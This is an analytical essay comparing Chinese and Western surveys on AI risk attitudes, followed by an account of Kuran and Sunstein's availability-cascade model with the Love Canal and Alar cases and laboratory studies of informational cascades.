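Zeng and Sun also suggest that Chinese scholars expect strong AI later than foreign ones do. In their survey, 89% of respondents chose a date up to and including "after 2120", while AI scholars in an earlier international survey reached 90% at around 2109. The comparison doesn't work because "after 2120" has no end date, so the 89% includes everyone who named any date. Most of the others presumably answered "never". The most common answer was 2050.

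### People who work on large models

*Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, is the closest thing to a survey of Chinese developers. It reports the answers of 566 people to an anonymous online questionnaire from the first days of April 2023, just after the pause letter. Zeng, who signed the letter, was one of the paper's four authors.

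Among respondents, 27% supported a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 6% wanted to pause research on all large models. Another 31% opposed a pause, and 30% thought it would have no effect. Among people who worked on large models, 46% opposed a pause. However, 81% of this group wanted every large model used in public-facing services to follow a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance.

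The report does not give the size of the group, but the two percentages exactly match 32 and 57 people out of 70. Even a random sample of 70 people would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The report also does not identify the respondents' employers, and the survey took place well before DeepSeek and Moonshot released the models that made them famous.

The written comments confirm that people can oppose a pause without dismissing the danger. Some opponents did dismiss it, because they thought large models were overrated and no future AI could do anything beyond human imagination. Others wanted to respond actively to the dangers without stopping development, or thought a real stop was impossible.

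### Researchers educated in Asia

The largest international survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the October 2023 round. AI Impacts emailed people who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2022, and 2,778 of them (15%) replied. In one question, it asked for the probability that future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

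The median answer was 10% among researchers with a first degree from Asia and 5% among those with one from North America or Europe. The Asian-educated researchers also expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than everyone else. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues add in the peer-reviewed version of 2025 that Asian-educated researchers had also expected this significantly sooner than North American-educated ones in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

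These results count against the view that Chinese researchers are calm because they think powerful AI is far away. But "Asia" includes India, Japan and South Korea as well as China, and where people studied doesn't establish their nationality or employer. A Tsinghua graduate may now work for Google in California. The median extinction estimate was 5% in both industry and academia, but "industry" covers far more than the companies that train the largest models.

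The Asian-educated researchers' higher extinction estimate also disappears in another question from the same survey. Researchers divided 100% probability among five possible outcomes of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, with extinction as an example of the worst. Asian-educated and North American-educated researchers both gave a median of 5% to the worst outcome. The Asian-educated group was more hopeful about the best outcome, giving it 15%, compared with 10% from the North American-educated group.

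Part of the explanation may be that people like round numbers. If many answers are either 5% or 10%, a small change in opinion can double the median. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that the median for the whole sample rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the next round, in December 2024. The mean was 18.3%, and the expected date for human-level AI moved from 2047 to 2042. The rise in the median over about a year was as large as the gap between Asia and North America.

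AI Impacts published this latest round in September 2026, during the American debate about slowing AI development and 21 months after researchers answered it. It had invited 19,874 researchers and analysed 1,580 replies, 1,489 of which included an extinction estimate, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neither press report breaks the answers down by country. AI Impacts thinks the sample under-represents staff at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less. If American companies publish less than Chinese ones, even a breakdown by country could compare Chinese developers with American academics.

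### Scepticism about an intelligence explosion

The interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) suggest a more specific disagreement than the surveys do, over whether AI could rapidly improve itself. Participants who knew Chinese research communities described widespread doubt that it could. A professor from China said their readers on the social network Weibo did not think rapid self-improvement was possible, or thought it was years away. The professor called Chinese AI companies "very application oriented" and said they just wanted to make some money.

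Several Europeans, particularly from Germany and Britain, described similar doubts in their own countries, and one PhD student contrasted these doubts with "Silicon Valley's completely different mindset". If they are right, Silicon Valley is the exception and China is fairly normal. Researchers who compared only Chinese and American developers would find a real gap but mistakenly look for its cause in something special about China.

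The interviewers say their international data is limited, and a professor's Weibo readers are unlikely to be representative of Chinese AI researchers. But the interviews fit Jacques Thibodeau's impression that Chinese companies don't believe in superintelligence, though Alibaba's chief executive is an exception.

### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

*Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) reports responses from 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, collected in April 2024. Corvino and Li recruited the students through "Treehole", a set of online forums open only to each university's current students, and paid each respondent 3 to 20 yuan. Most students (80%) agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society, and 7.5% disagreed.

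Several of the survey's questions were based on American polls, which makes it the most useful direct comparison, though the Chinese respondents were elite students and the Americans were ordinary adults.

| Subject | Chinese students | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI could end the human race | 17% agree, 64% disagree | YouGov: 17% very likely, 27% somewhat likely |
| A six-month pause | 35% for, 43% against | YouGov: 58–61% for, 19–23% against; Rethink Priorities: 51% for, 25% against |
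| AI will become more intelligent than people | 50% agree, 33% disagree | Rethink Priorities: 67% at least moderately likely |
| Government regulation of AI | 85% for, 6% against | Harris-MITRE: 82% for; Rethink Priorities: 70% for; Monmouth: 55% for |
| Rank of AI among causes of extinction | Last | Rethink Priorities: last |

The students in the last row put existential risk near the top when asked about the most worrying risks from AI. It came second to surveillance in first-place votes, and third after surveillance and misinformation when all the rankings were combined. In a separate question, they ranked misaligned AI behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics as a likely cause of human extinction. That ranking has caused some confusion, and led at least one reader to conclude that the students barely cared about existential risk.

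The two results are compatible, because a student may think extinction is among the worst things AI could do and still expect a nuclear war to come first. Americans also rank AI last among the causes of extinction, so that ranking is not evidence of a national difference.

Most of the students (60.7%) also believed that AI will not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperate, while 25.7% thought it would be safe regardless. This suggests that many future Chinese engineers and officials would not see an agreement with Washington as pointless. They may not fear extinction, though, since "safely" could refer to weapons, accidents or an arms race.

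Another possible difference is that technical knowledge makes American students more worried about AI and Chinese students more sceptical. The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) found that the 98 students who had taken a class on AI tended to expect superhuman systems sooner than the 175 who had not, and were more likely to take extinction seriously. In China, Tsinghua students said they knew more about AI than Peking University students did, but were less likely to believe it would surpass human intelligence. However, Americans who are already worried may choose to take AI classes, so this is weak evidence and a better study is needed.

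### Optimism among the public

Large polls of the general public have measured optimism about AI more than fear of it. In 2022, the market research company Ipsos asked people in many countries whether AI had more benefits than drawbacks. In China, 78% of respondents said it did, the highest share in any country surveyed, compared with 35% in the United States. These figures are too old to describe opinion in 2026.

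Someone can also expect AI to bring cheaper medicine and more interesting work and still give it a 5% chance of killing everyone. Of the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. The Ipsos result is therefore almost no evidence of how many Chinese people fear extinction.

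Differences within a country can be nearly as large as the one Ipsos found. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 56% of American AI experts, but 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. A comparison of Chinese AI researchers with the American public would therefore show a wide gap even if Chinese and American researchers held the same views.

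### Who answers an online survey

Online surveys in China reach educated people in cities far more easily than farmers or older people. In the 2023 pause survey, 92% of respondents already knew about very large AI models and 85% had used products based on them. No general sample of Chinese adults would have produced figures that high in April 2023. The student survey's sample, drawn from two universities, is even less typical of the country.

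A skew toward educated city dwellers is a less serious problem for a study of developers than for an election poll. The people who train models at Moonshot or Alibaba are also educated city dwellers, so a sample of Tsinghua students probably resembles them more than a representative sample of China would.

A bigger worry is that people who care about AI risk are more likely to answer questions about it. This effect can be large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at a public event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event, their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023.

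The WeChat contacts who answered Zeng and Sun's questionnaire may well have been unusually interested in the subject, given Zeng's prominence. AI Impacts tried to avoid this problem by keeping its invitations vague about the survey's topic, and found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates.

### How people use a scale

Even with a perfect translation, people may use the same answer options differently. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) asked 60 people in China and 52 in Germany to rate statements about AI. All the Germans who rated the idea that AI might know people's secrets gave it the lowest possible score, while the Chinese average was mildly positive. The lowest Chinese average for any statement, the one about misuse by criminals, was halfway between neutral and the lowest possible score. Either the Chinese respondents had milder feelings or they avoided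 the ends of the scale. One remedy, called anchoring vignettes, is to have everyone rate the same short fictional cases first.

Corvino and Li's student survey has a similar puzzle. It reused an American question about how much people worry about AI in daily life. Among American adults, 72% worried little or not at all, compared with 49% of the Chinese students, even though the students were very hopeful about AI in general. The students may have been more anxious, but the 49% includes people who said they were "somewhat" worried, and a Chinese reader may take that phrase more lightly than an American does.

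A tendency to agree with almost any statement, another possible distortion, cannot explain the students' optimism, because the same students who agreed that AI would do more good than harm mostly rejected the statement about human extinction. More of them also opposed a pause than supported one.

Wording can matter more than nationality. In Zeng and Sun's survey, 68% of Chinese respondents saw an existential danger, compared with 17% of the Chinese students. That 51-point gap is larger than any China–US gap in the table. The samples differed, but a likely reason for the gap is that Zeng and Sun asked about a machine at least as capable as people, while a third of the students doubted that AI would ever be more intelligent than humans. A writer could use one survey to argue that the Chinese are more frightened than Americans and the other to argue that they are much calmer.

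### What is safe to say

Some answers carry more political risk than others in China, so a survey may record preference falsification as well as belief. The most obvious problem is the student survey's question about regulation. The Jamestown Foundation, the American research group that published the survey, gives the wording as "AI should be regulated by the Chinese government". Agreeing was safe, since the government was already regulating AI. Opposing government regulation is a common political opinion in the United States, but less so in Beijing.

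A researcher who worked on the student survey knew of no poll measuring how many Chinese people support government regulation in general, and thought the question might be slightly taboo. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much of the 85% reflects views on AI in particular.

Students also had to give a WeChat ID to get paid, so they may not have felt anonymous. Even so, they ranked surveillance as the top risk of AI more often than any other risk. That was not the safest answer in a country that uses AI for surveillance on a large scale, although some may have been thinking of companies or foreign governments.

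This problem should affect the questions about extinction less. In April 2024 the leadership had no firm public position on whether AI could end humanity, and a student had little to lose from either answer. The optimism students reported is more doubtful, because the Party presents AI as essential to the country's future. A list experiment, in which people report only how many statements on a list they agree with, could show whether students privately have more doubts than they express.

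### Which differences survive

Chinese optimism about the benefits of AI is the best-supported survey finding. It appears in a general poll, among students at two universities and in the small comparison with Germany. In the 2023 pause survey, 86% of respondents also expected large models to have a positive effect on society. Political caution may have inflated these figures, but it would have to be very strong to explain all of a 43-point gap. The gap could be much smaller among developers, since American experts are far more hopeful than the American public.

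Chinese respondents in these samples were less likely to support a pause than Americans, but the difference may have little to do with nationality. About a third of the Chinese respondents in 2023 and 2024 supported one, compared with more than half of American adults. When AI Impacts asked researchers around the world in December 2024 what pace of development they would prefer, 34% wanted it slower, 34% faster and 29% about the same. The questions differ, but on this evidence the Chinese students' views look similar to those of AI researchers worldwide.

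There is no good evidence that Chinese respondents in general consider extinction less likely. The students considered it less likely than American adults did, but Asian-educated researchers gave higher estimates than North American ones on one question and the same estimates on another. The groups also rank their worries similarly. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 83% of researchers were seriously concerned about false information and 46% about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

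Researchers educated in Asia gave earlier timelines in three surveys, so the difference is unlikely to be an accident of one sample. Only a separate figure for China would show whether the same is true there. Chinese developers may still differ from Silicon Valley in doubting an intelligence explosion, but the evidence for this is a few interviews. The best available numbers on developers themselves come from perhaps 70 people who were working on large models in April 2023. The survey included questions about pauses and rules, but none about how likely AI was to destroy humanity.

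## The availability-cascade model

Few survey answers from developers are available, and the number of public warnings is a good guide to what developers believe only if the people who issue the warnings have each weighed the danger for themselves. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes what can happen when people rely on each other's judgment instead. Kuran and Sunstein wanted to explain why American regulators spent heavily on some small dangers while neglecting much larger ones.

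In this model, an availability cascade reinforces itself. Each person who reacts to a belief makes it more prominent in public debate, and so more plausible to the next person. The model combines this tendency to find prominent beliefs plausible with two reasons for following other people, who may know better and may disapprove of anyone who disagrees.

### Judging by what comes to mind

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. This shortcut is often sensible because common things tend to be easier to remember, but it misleads people when an example is memorable for some other reason. For instance, people may overestimate how common AIDS is if several of their friends have it, and underestimate it if they know nobody who does.

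News coverage has a similar effect. Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* contrasts heat waves, which get little public attention, with air travel, which worries people partly because its dangers come readily to mind. Collisions with deer killed about 100 people in the United States in 1996, but most Americans were far more afraid of industrial waste dumps, which were in the news much more often.

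A vivid event can frighten millions of people without starting a cascade. If they all watch the same plane crash on television and each becomes afraid of flying, nobody's fear depends on anyone else's. Kuran and Sunstein call it a cascade only when some people's alarm frightens others, whose alarm frightens still more. Laboratory studies of the availability heuristic usually leave out this social influence, because the subjects answer alone.

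### Copying other people's beliefs

In an informational cascade, people who know little about a subject treat the apparent beliefs of others as evidence, which can be rational. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that even careful reasoners can end up ignoring their own information.

In a simple version of their model, a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and people decide in turn whether to accept it. Each person has a private signal, such as a test result, that is right with a probability p greater than one half. People can see earlier decisions but not the signals behind them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

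Suppose the claim is true.

1. The first person has only a private signal and follows it, so they accept the claim with probability p.
2. The second person makes the same decision if their own signal agrees with it. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and the second person tosses a coin.
3. If the first two people both accepted, the third accepts too, whatever their own signal. The first person certainly had a favourable signal and the second probably did, which together outweigh one unfavourable signal.
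4. The fourth person knows that the third would have accepted anyway, so the third decision tells them nothing new. They are in the same position as the third person, and so is everyone after them.

If the claim is true, the first two people both accept it with probability p × [p + (1−p)/2], or p(p+1)/2, which starts a correct cascade. They both reject it with probability (1−p)(2−p)/2, which starts a wrong cascade. They disagree with probability p(1−p), and the third person then decides from their own signal alone, as the first person did.

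| Reliability of each signal (p) | Correct cascade after two people | Wrong cascade | No cascade yet | Share of cascades that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 37% |
| 0.7 | 0.595 | 0.195 | 0.21 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.055 | 0.09 | 6% |

At p = 0.7, about a quarter of all cascades end up wrong. Cascades also start quickly, and the chance that ten people will decide without starting one is 0.21⁵, or about 1 in 2,400.

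Suppose a hundred people in a row have accepted the claim. An observer who understands the process should be about 75% confident that it is true, the same as after the first two acceptances. If they had all written down their signals in secret instead, the majority would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Together they had enough information to settle the question, but almost all of it stayed hidden because they copied each other.

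Such a consensus is also fragile. At p = 0.7, one public test result against the claim would break the cascade, even if the test was no more reliable than one person's private signal. The next person would go back to following their own signal, however many people had accepted the claim before.

Real conversations are less extreme, because people can give their reasons as well as their conclusions. Some people also know much more than others, and Kuran and Sunstein expect those with good information of their own to resist a cascade. They think listeners are influenced by how much they trust the speakers as well as by how many speakers agree. If a spokesman for chemical manufacturers joined a hundred people who said a waste site was safe, he might make listeners more suspicious.

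Financial markets also have flexible prices, which seem to discourage traders from herding (Romano, *Informational cascades in financial economics*). Copying earlier buyers becomes more expensive as the price rises, whereas opinions have no price that rises as more people repeat them in public.

### Preference falsification and reputational cascades

Neill points out in *Cascade Effects* that the informational model suits choices such as investments, where one option is objectively right and everyone wants to find it. When people talk about danger, they often also want approval. In a reputational cascade, they voice the dominant view, or at least stop contradicting it, because they would otherwise lose friends, votes or a career. Each person who does so adds to the pressure on the rest.

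The underlying behaviour is the same preference falsification that makes public statements in China hard to interpret. Kuran and Sunstein use that term only for misstating what one wants. They use "knowledge falsification" for misstating what one believes to be true. An official who supports moving families away from a waste site, though he privately thinks the plan is ludicrous, is falsifying a preference. If he endorses a report that the site is deadly while knowing of data that cast doubt on it, he is falsifying his knowledge. Someone might do only one of these, as an engineer would if he honestly said that AI could kill everyone but felt obliged to support a pause he didn't want.

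People may lie outright about what they believe, but more often they leave out a doubt or make a mild worry sound like a strong one. Some only want to avoid a long, tedious argument about why they disagree with a popular view. Others want what Kuran and Sunstein call reputational insurance. For example, an official who thinks a chemical spill is harmless may sound worried in case the public later decides it was a disaster.

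People can also falsify their views in different directions for different audiences. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a graduate student who plays down a toxic spill in front of her sceptical supervisors and then exaggerates it to reporters. Neither statement is what she thinks. A researcher who noticed the contradiction couldn't assume that her private remark was the sincere one.

Neither kind of falsification is always harmful. A meeting of specialists may go better if the one person who knows nothing about the subject goes along with the others.

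The outcome of social pressure can depend on tiny differences between people. Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group that has to join before they will. The same idea applies to speaking up about a danger. If a hundred people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 percent, the first speaks without waiting for anyone, the second speaks once one person has, and the third once two have, until all hundred have spoken.

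If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still speaks, but nobody else is willing to speak after hearing only one person, so the other 99 stay silent. The average threshold has risen from 49.5 to 49.51. An observer who knew only the outcomes would probably conclude that the first group was alarmed and the second was calm, though 99 of the 100 people are the same in both.

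### How the two cascades combine

Kuran and Sunstein show with a small example how pretence can create sincere belief. Two people say that a waste site is dangerous. A third doubts it but agrees with them to avoid seeming callous. A fourth hears three worried people, doesn't know that one of them is pretending, and becomes genuinely afraid. Even people who suspect that others are exaggerating may not discount what they hear enough.

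Doubts become harder to find as warnings spread. At first, a sceptical resident can talk to sceptical neighbours and read cautious editorials. Later she meets fewer people who share her doubts, and she begins to wonder whether she has missed something obvious. If she gives in, the next sceptic has one fewer ally. In time, younger people may grow up without hearing the objections.

An availability entrepreneur is someone who deliberately tries to start or steer this process. They may run a campaign group, a company or a government department, and their motives may be selfish or altruistic. Many believe what they say, since they are as prone to the availability heuristic as anyone else and spend their time among people who agree with them. In the threshold example, a campaigner could start a cascade in the second group by bringing in one outside speaker. Two people would then have spoken, so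 the people with thresholds of 2 would join in, and soon everyone would be talking.

A cascade stops when nobody can gain by changing what they say. Kuran and Sunstein warn that the resulting consensus can outlive the evidence that started it, because anyone who comes to doubt it would become unpopular by saying so and would be unlikely to change the debate alone. But the consensus can also collapse suddenly if a small shock reveals how many people privately doubt it.

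The same facts can therefore lead to very different public opinions. Kuran and Sunstein contrast France, where most people accepted nuclear power, with the United States, where many feared it. They think such differences can arise without deep cultural causes, because the outcome may depend on which cascade happened to start first. A cascade can stay within one profession or political group, or set off others abroad, as American campaigns against second-hand smoke did. A gap between what Chinese and American developers say about extinction could likewise arise even if both had the same evidence and values.

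### Love Canal

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste in an abandoned canal there. It covered the waste with earth and sold the site to the local school board for one dollar. The area later got a school, a playground and more than 200 houses. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain, and local newspapers began to report residents' fears about their health.

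Tests found low levels of carcinogens in basements near the dump. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed this in 1978 but did not consider the levels threatening. Lois Gibbs, a resident, organised a petition, went door to door and became president of the homeowners' association. Kuran and Sunstein call her a leading availability entrepreneur. She and other activists once took a child's and an adult's coffin to the state capitol to keep the story in the news.

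In their account, both kinds of cascade occurred. Residents learned about the danger mostly from each other and from the press, and the health department's figures meant little to them because nobody explained them. Expressing doubt also became risky. People accused sceptics of helping a cover-up, and residents shouted "murderer" at the governor, who was in a close race for re-election.

In August 1978, the governor agreed to relocate 239 families and President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency. In May 1980, newspapers reported a leaked study that had found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Scientists later discredited it, but that month some residents held two EPA officials hostage, and Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families the next day. Congress then passed the Superfund law to clean up abandoned waste sites across the country. By 1994, Congress had allocated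 $13.6 billion to the programme.

Follow-up studies by New York's health department found no abnormal health trends among residents. A 1982 EPA study of 6,000 soil, air and groundwater samples from the evacuated area and elsewhere reported no evidence of environmental contamination at Love Canal. Kuran and Sunstein concluded that nobody had proved the site was ever a significant risk to anyone.

That is a weaker conclusion than saying the site was safe. Samples taken after the evacuation can't show what people breathed in their basements before it, and a study of so few families could easily miss a modest increase in a rare disease. Kuran and Sunstein also rely heavily on one sceptical book for the science, Aaron Wildavsky's *But Is It True?* (1995). Gibbs drew the opposite lesson from the episode, writing when her book was reissued in 1998 that government protects people from such poisoning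 only when they force it to.

The argument about priorities is stronger, because it doesn't require the risk to have been zero. About 400,000 Americans were dying each year from tobacco and 300,000 from poor diet and lack of exercise, and the government spent little to prevent these deaths. Even if the waste had harmed some residents, the same billions could probably have saved many more lives elsewhere.

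### The Alar scare

Alar was a chemical that apple growers used to keep fruit on the tree longer. About 1% of it was UDMH, a carcinogen. In early 1989, preliminary results from a study by the manufacturer, Uniroyal, showed more tumours in rodents given high doses of UDMH, but no change in those given moderate doses of Alar. An environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), used these results to estimate that 4,700 to 6,200 preschool children would get cancer, or about one in 4,200 exposed.

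The television programme *60 Minutes* presented the Alar story in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. The NRDC had planned for people to hear its message repeatedly from many media in a short time, so that the story would keep going by itself. Schools stopped serving apples, and one caller asked whether apple juice was safe to pour down the drain. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000, but by then demand for apples had collapsed, and Uniroyal stopped selling Alar in the United States before the end of the year.

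The EPA later lowered its estimate to one in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the NRDC's figure. A United Nations panel went further and concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge in a footnote that others disagreed. In 1998, David Rall and Philip Landrigan wrote in the Washington Post that the episode was "based on solid science". Apple growers sued the makers of *60 Minutes* and lost because they couldn't prove its claims were false, but that does not mean the claims were true.

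The case is better evidence of exaggeration than of an imaginary danger. Applying the EPA's later estimate to the number of children implied by the NRDC's figures gives roughly 80 to 100 cancers instead of several thousand. Kuran and Sunstein themselves call one in 250,000 a "nontrivial risk". A parent could know the correct figure and still object to exposing children to the risk for better-looking apples.

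### The proposed safeguards

Kuran and Sunstein wanted governments to take public alarm seriously without automatically obeying it. They proposed several reforms to American institutions:

- Outside scientists would review the evidence behind new regulations.
- Agencies would compare the costs and benefits of a rule, including any new dangers it created. After the crash of TWA Flight 800 in 1996, for example, stricter airport security may have led some people to drive, which is more dangerous than flying.
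- A committee in Congress would rank different risks, and a stronger office in the executive branch would set priorities across agencies.
- Courts would reject rules that did more harm than good.
- An independent website would give the best estimates of many risks and explain scientific disagreements. It would also publish anonymous polls beside polls that were not anonymous.
- People who knowingly spread false claims about a product could have to pay damages. Kuran and Sunstein were tentative about this, since the threat of a lawsuit might also discourage true warnings.

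The website targets the mechanisms of a cascade more directly than the other reforms do. Reliable estimates would give people something to rely on besides their neighbours' opinions, and a gap between the two kinds of poll would reveal preference falsification. But the website would work only if people trusted it, and Kuran and Sunstein feared that it would be hard to keep a government-run one nonpartisan.

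Most of the other safeguards slow decisions down. That helps when a danger is exaggerated, but it can do harm when the danger is real and growing. They also work best when scientists can estimate the risk, as they could for Alar by testing it on mice. A cost-benefit analysis of a disaster that has never happened would depend mostly on a guessed probability.

### What public fear can express

Some researchers on risk object that experts and the public have "rival rationalities". An expert may count only deaths or lost years of life. Other people also care whether victims chose to take the risk, whether it falls unfairly on some groups, and whether it could cause a catastrophe or harm future generations. Someone who fears a waste dump more than a bicycle may know that bicycles kill more people, but think it worse to poison a family than to let adults take a risk they enjoy.

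Kuran and Sunstein accept much of this. They say that even if regulating bicycles would save more lives than regulating coal-fired power plants, it should not automatically take priority. But they want such judgements to rest on an accurate understanding of the facts, and they suspect that many apparent values come from a cascade. People may have learned from public debate that deaths from industrial waste are outrageous and deaths from deer are bad luck. Sunstein adds that experts sometimes worry less because they consider a technology's benefits as well as its harm, while the public sees only the harm.

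One way to tell whether an objection comes from a value or a mistake is to correct the facts and see whether people still object. If frightened parents had relaxed on hearing the EPA's estimate for Alar, their fear would have depended on the wrong number. If they had still objected because small children cannot consent to a risk, their objection would have expressed a value that the estimate did not include.

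### A cascade can carry a true belief

Showing that a belief spread through a cascade does not refute it. In the example with p = 0.7, about three-quarters of cascades are correct. An observer who started out undecided and then discovered that the consensus was a pure informational cascade should still lean towards believing it, but with much less confidence than if a hundred people had reached the same conclusion independently. A purely reputational cascade provides less evidence, because people who speak only to gain approval might have said the same thing whether or not it was true.

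Kuran and Sunstein repeatedly say that cascades can do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. A campaigner may have to exploit people's mental shortcuts to overcome their apathy about a real danger. Sunstein also cites a collection of cases in which governments responded too slowly to real risks, including asbestos and sulphur dioxide. An earlier cascade might have saved lives in such cases.

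The examples Kuran and Sunstein use don't show how often cascades mislead people. They chose three scares in which they thought the evidence was weak, and said that readers who disagreed about one could substitute another. They also joke that their vivid stories exploit readers' own availability heuristic. Choosing cases this way is fair for illustrating a mechanism, but to estimate how often public alarm is mistaken, researchers would need a sample that also included alarms that proved justified.

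### Making the model testable

A more serious weakness is that the model can explain almost any outcome after the fact. One can explain rising public fear by a cascade, a lack of worry by a cascade of silence that hid the danger, and people ignoring constant warnings by some stronger force. Kuran and Sunstein describe a case of the last kind, in which a significant share of gay men in the United States continued to have unprotected sex in the 1980s despite heavy media coverage of AIDS. They attribute this to sexual drives, group norms and rationalisation, and admit that they cannot say exactly why some cases depart further from the model than others.

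Threshold models have the same problem. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, examined their use in explaining the Arab Spring uprisings and noted that small differences in people's thresholds can change a model's outcome. Nobody can observe those thresholds directly, so a theorist can always explain an uprising by supposing that they were low enough, or the absence of one by supposing that there was a gap between them somewhere.

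The model is much more useful if researchers decide in advance what would count against it. The main rival explanation is that many people responded independently to the same evidence.

| Explanation | How opinion should change | Public and anonymous answers | People with good information of their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | Soon after the evidence appears, even among people who haven't heard others' reactions | Similar | Change their minds at least as readily as others |
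| Informational cascade | From person to person, after people see what others think | Similar | Are influenced less than others |
| Reputational cascade | As approval and disapproval shift | More agreement in public | May repeat a view they privately doubt |

A full availability cascade would combine the last two patterns, which makes it harder to recognise than either alone, but some findings would count clearly against it. For example, if people who had never heard each other's opinions became equally worried at the same time, and expressed the same views anonymously, a cascade would explain little of their worry.

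Psychologists and economists have tested parts of the model in laboratories, where they can control what each person knows. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) review about three decades of research on informational cascades in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* and still see a need for more empirical work. Kuran and Sunstein's model combines informational cascades, social pressure and the availability heuristic. It has more parts than the models in that literature, so it is harder to test as a whole.

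### Experts and silence

Experts are exposed to cascades too. A scientist who can judge a paper in her own field usually has to trust colleagues about the field next door, just as a Love Canal resident trusted neighbours. She also has to protect her reputation with those colleagues, who may review her papers and decide on her grants. Kuran and Sunstein warn in a footnote that scientists may contribute to a cascade for these reasons, and recommend anonymity for reviewers. They add that experts with scientific models tend to be more overconfident than laypeople when outcomes are especially hard to predict.

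Sunstein describes what looks like a cascade among specialists in international law. The precautionary principle, which calls for action against possible dangers before they are fully proven, appears in some form in at least 14 international documents. He suggests that negotiators assume it must be sensible because others have used it so often. A country that rejected it would also risk condemnation, because many people see the principle as a sign of commitment to the environment. Both motives would influence even highly educated negotiators.

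Expertise offers some protection. A toxicologist who has examined the Alar data has a better private signal than a worried parent, so it takes more contrary opinion to change her mind. But this protects her only on questions she has studied herself.

Silence can spread the same way alarm does. Kuran and Sunstein imagine people who believe that global warming is serious but keep quiet because others treat anyone who says so as a fanatic. Each person who stays quiet makes the next warning seem more eccentric. People with no information of their own may then conclude that there is nothing to worry about, because they assume they would have heard about a serious problem.

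In the second threshold group, 99 people stay silent, but all of them would speak if enough others did. We can infer almost nothing from their silence about how worried they are, and the same could be true of engineers at a company where nobody mentions extinction. Anonymous questions could reveal worries that people are hiding, but not a danger they had never considered because nobody around them had brought it up.

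## Experiments on cascades and on AI-risk messages

Researchers have tested most steps of the availability-cascade model one at a time, using urns, pop songs, trivia and wine. They have good evidence that people follow popular choices and that repetition makes a statement seem truer. The evidence on social pressure is more limited and comes mainly from small groups of students. The experiments on AI risk measured how people respond to a message they read alone, and none tracked alarm about AI as it spread from person to person.

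### Copying other people's guesses

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the theory of informational cascades with a game. Participants took turns guessing aloud which of two urns the experimenters were using, and earned money for correct guesses. Before guessing, each person privately saw a ball from the urn. Later participants knew the earlier guesses but not which balls the earlier participants had seen. In most rounds where it was rational to follow the earlier guesses rather than their own ball, participants did so.

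The participants may not have reasoned as the theory assumes, though. In the simplest version of the game, siding with the majority gives the same answer as working out the probabilities. In a version where counting earlier guesses gave the wrong answer, error rates rose as high as 50%, which suggests many people were just counting guesses.

Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested in a follow-up whether people in these games update their beliefs rationally. They found little sign that people do, and the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained participants' choices much better. People who follow that rule give too much weight to their own evidence and too little to other people's choices.

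Stubbornness of this kind makes cascades rarer but more accurate. If each person's own evidence is right with probability p, and people follow it until the other side leads by at least k earlier guesses, the share of cascades that settle on the wrong answer is 1 / (1 + (p/(1−p))^k). At p = 0.7, copying becomes rational at a lead of two, and 16% of cascades are wrong. The earlier figure of 25% was higher because undecided people tossed a coin. If people wait for a lead of three, only 7% are wrong. An overconfident crowd can therefore reach better conclusions than a perfectly rational one, because its members reveal more of what they know.

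People also commonly mistake repetition of one source for independent agreement, which makes cascades more dangerous. Yousif et al. (2019) compared a true consensus, where several sources reach a conclusion independently, with a false one, where they all rely on the same original source. Participants failed to discount the false consensus, even immediately after saying that a true one was more believable. People could make the same mistake with warnings from Huang Tiejun and Yoshua Bengio, which may share a source.

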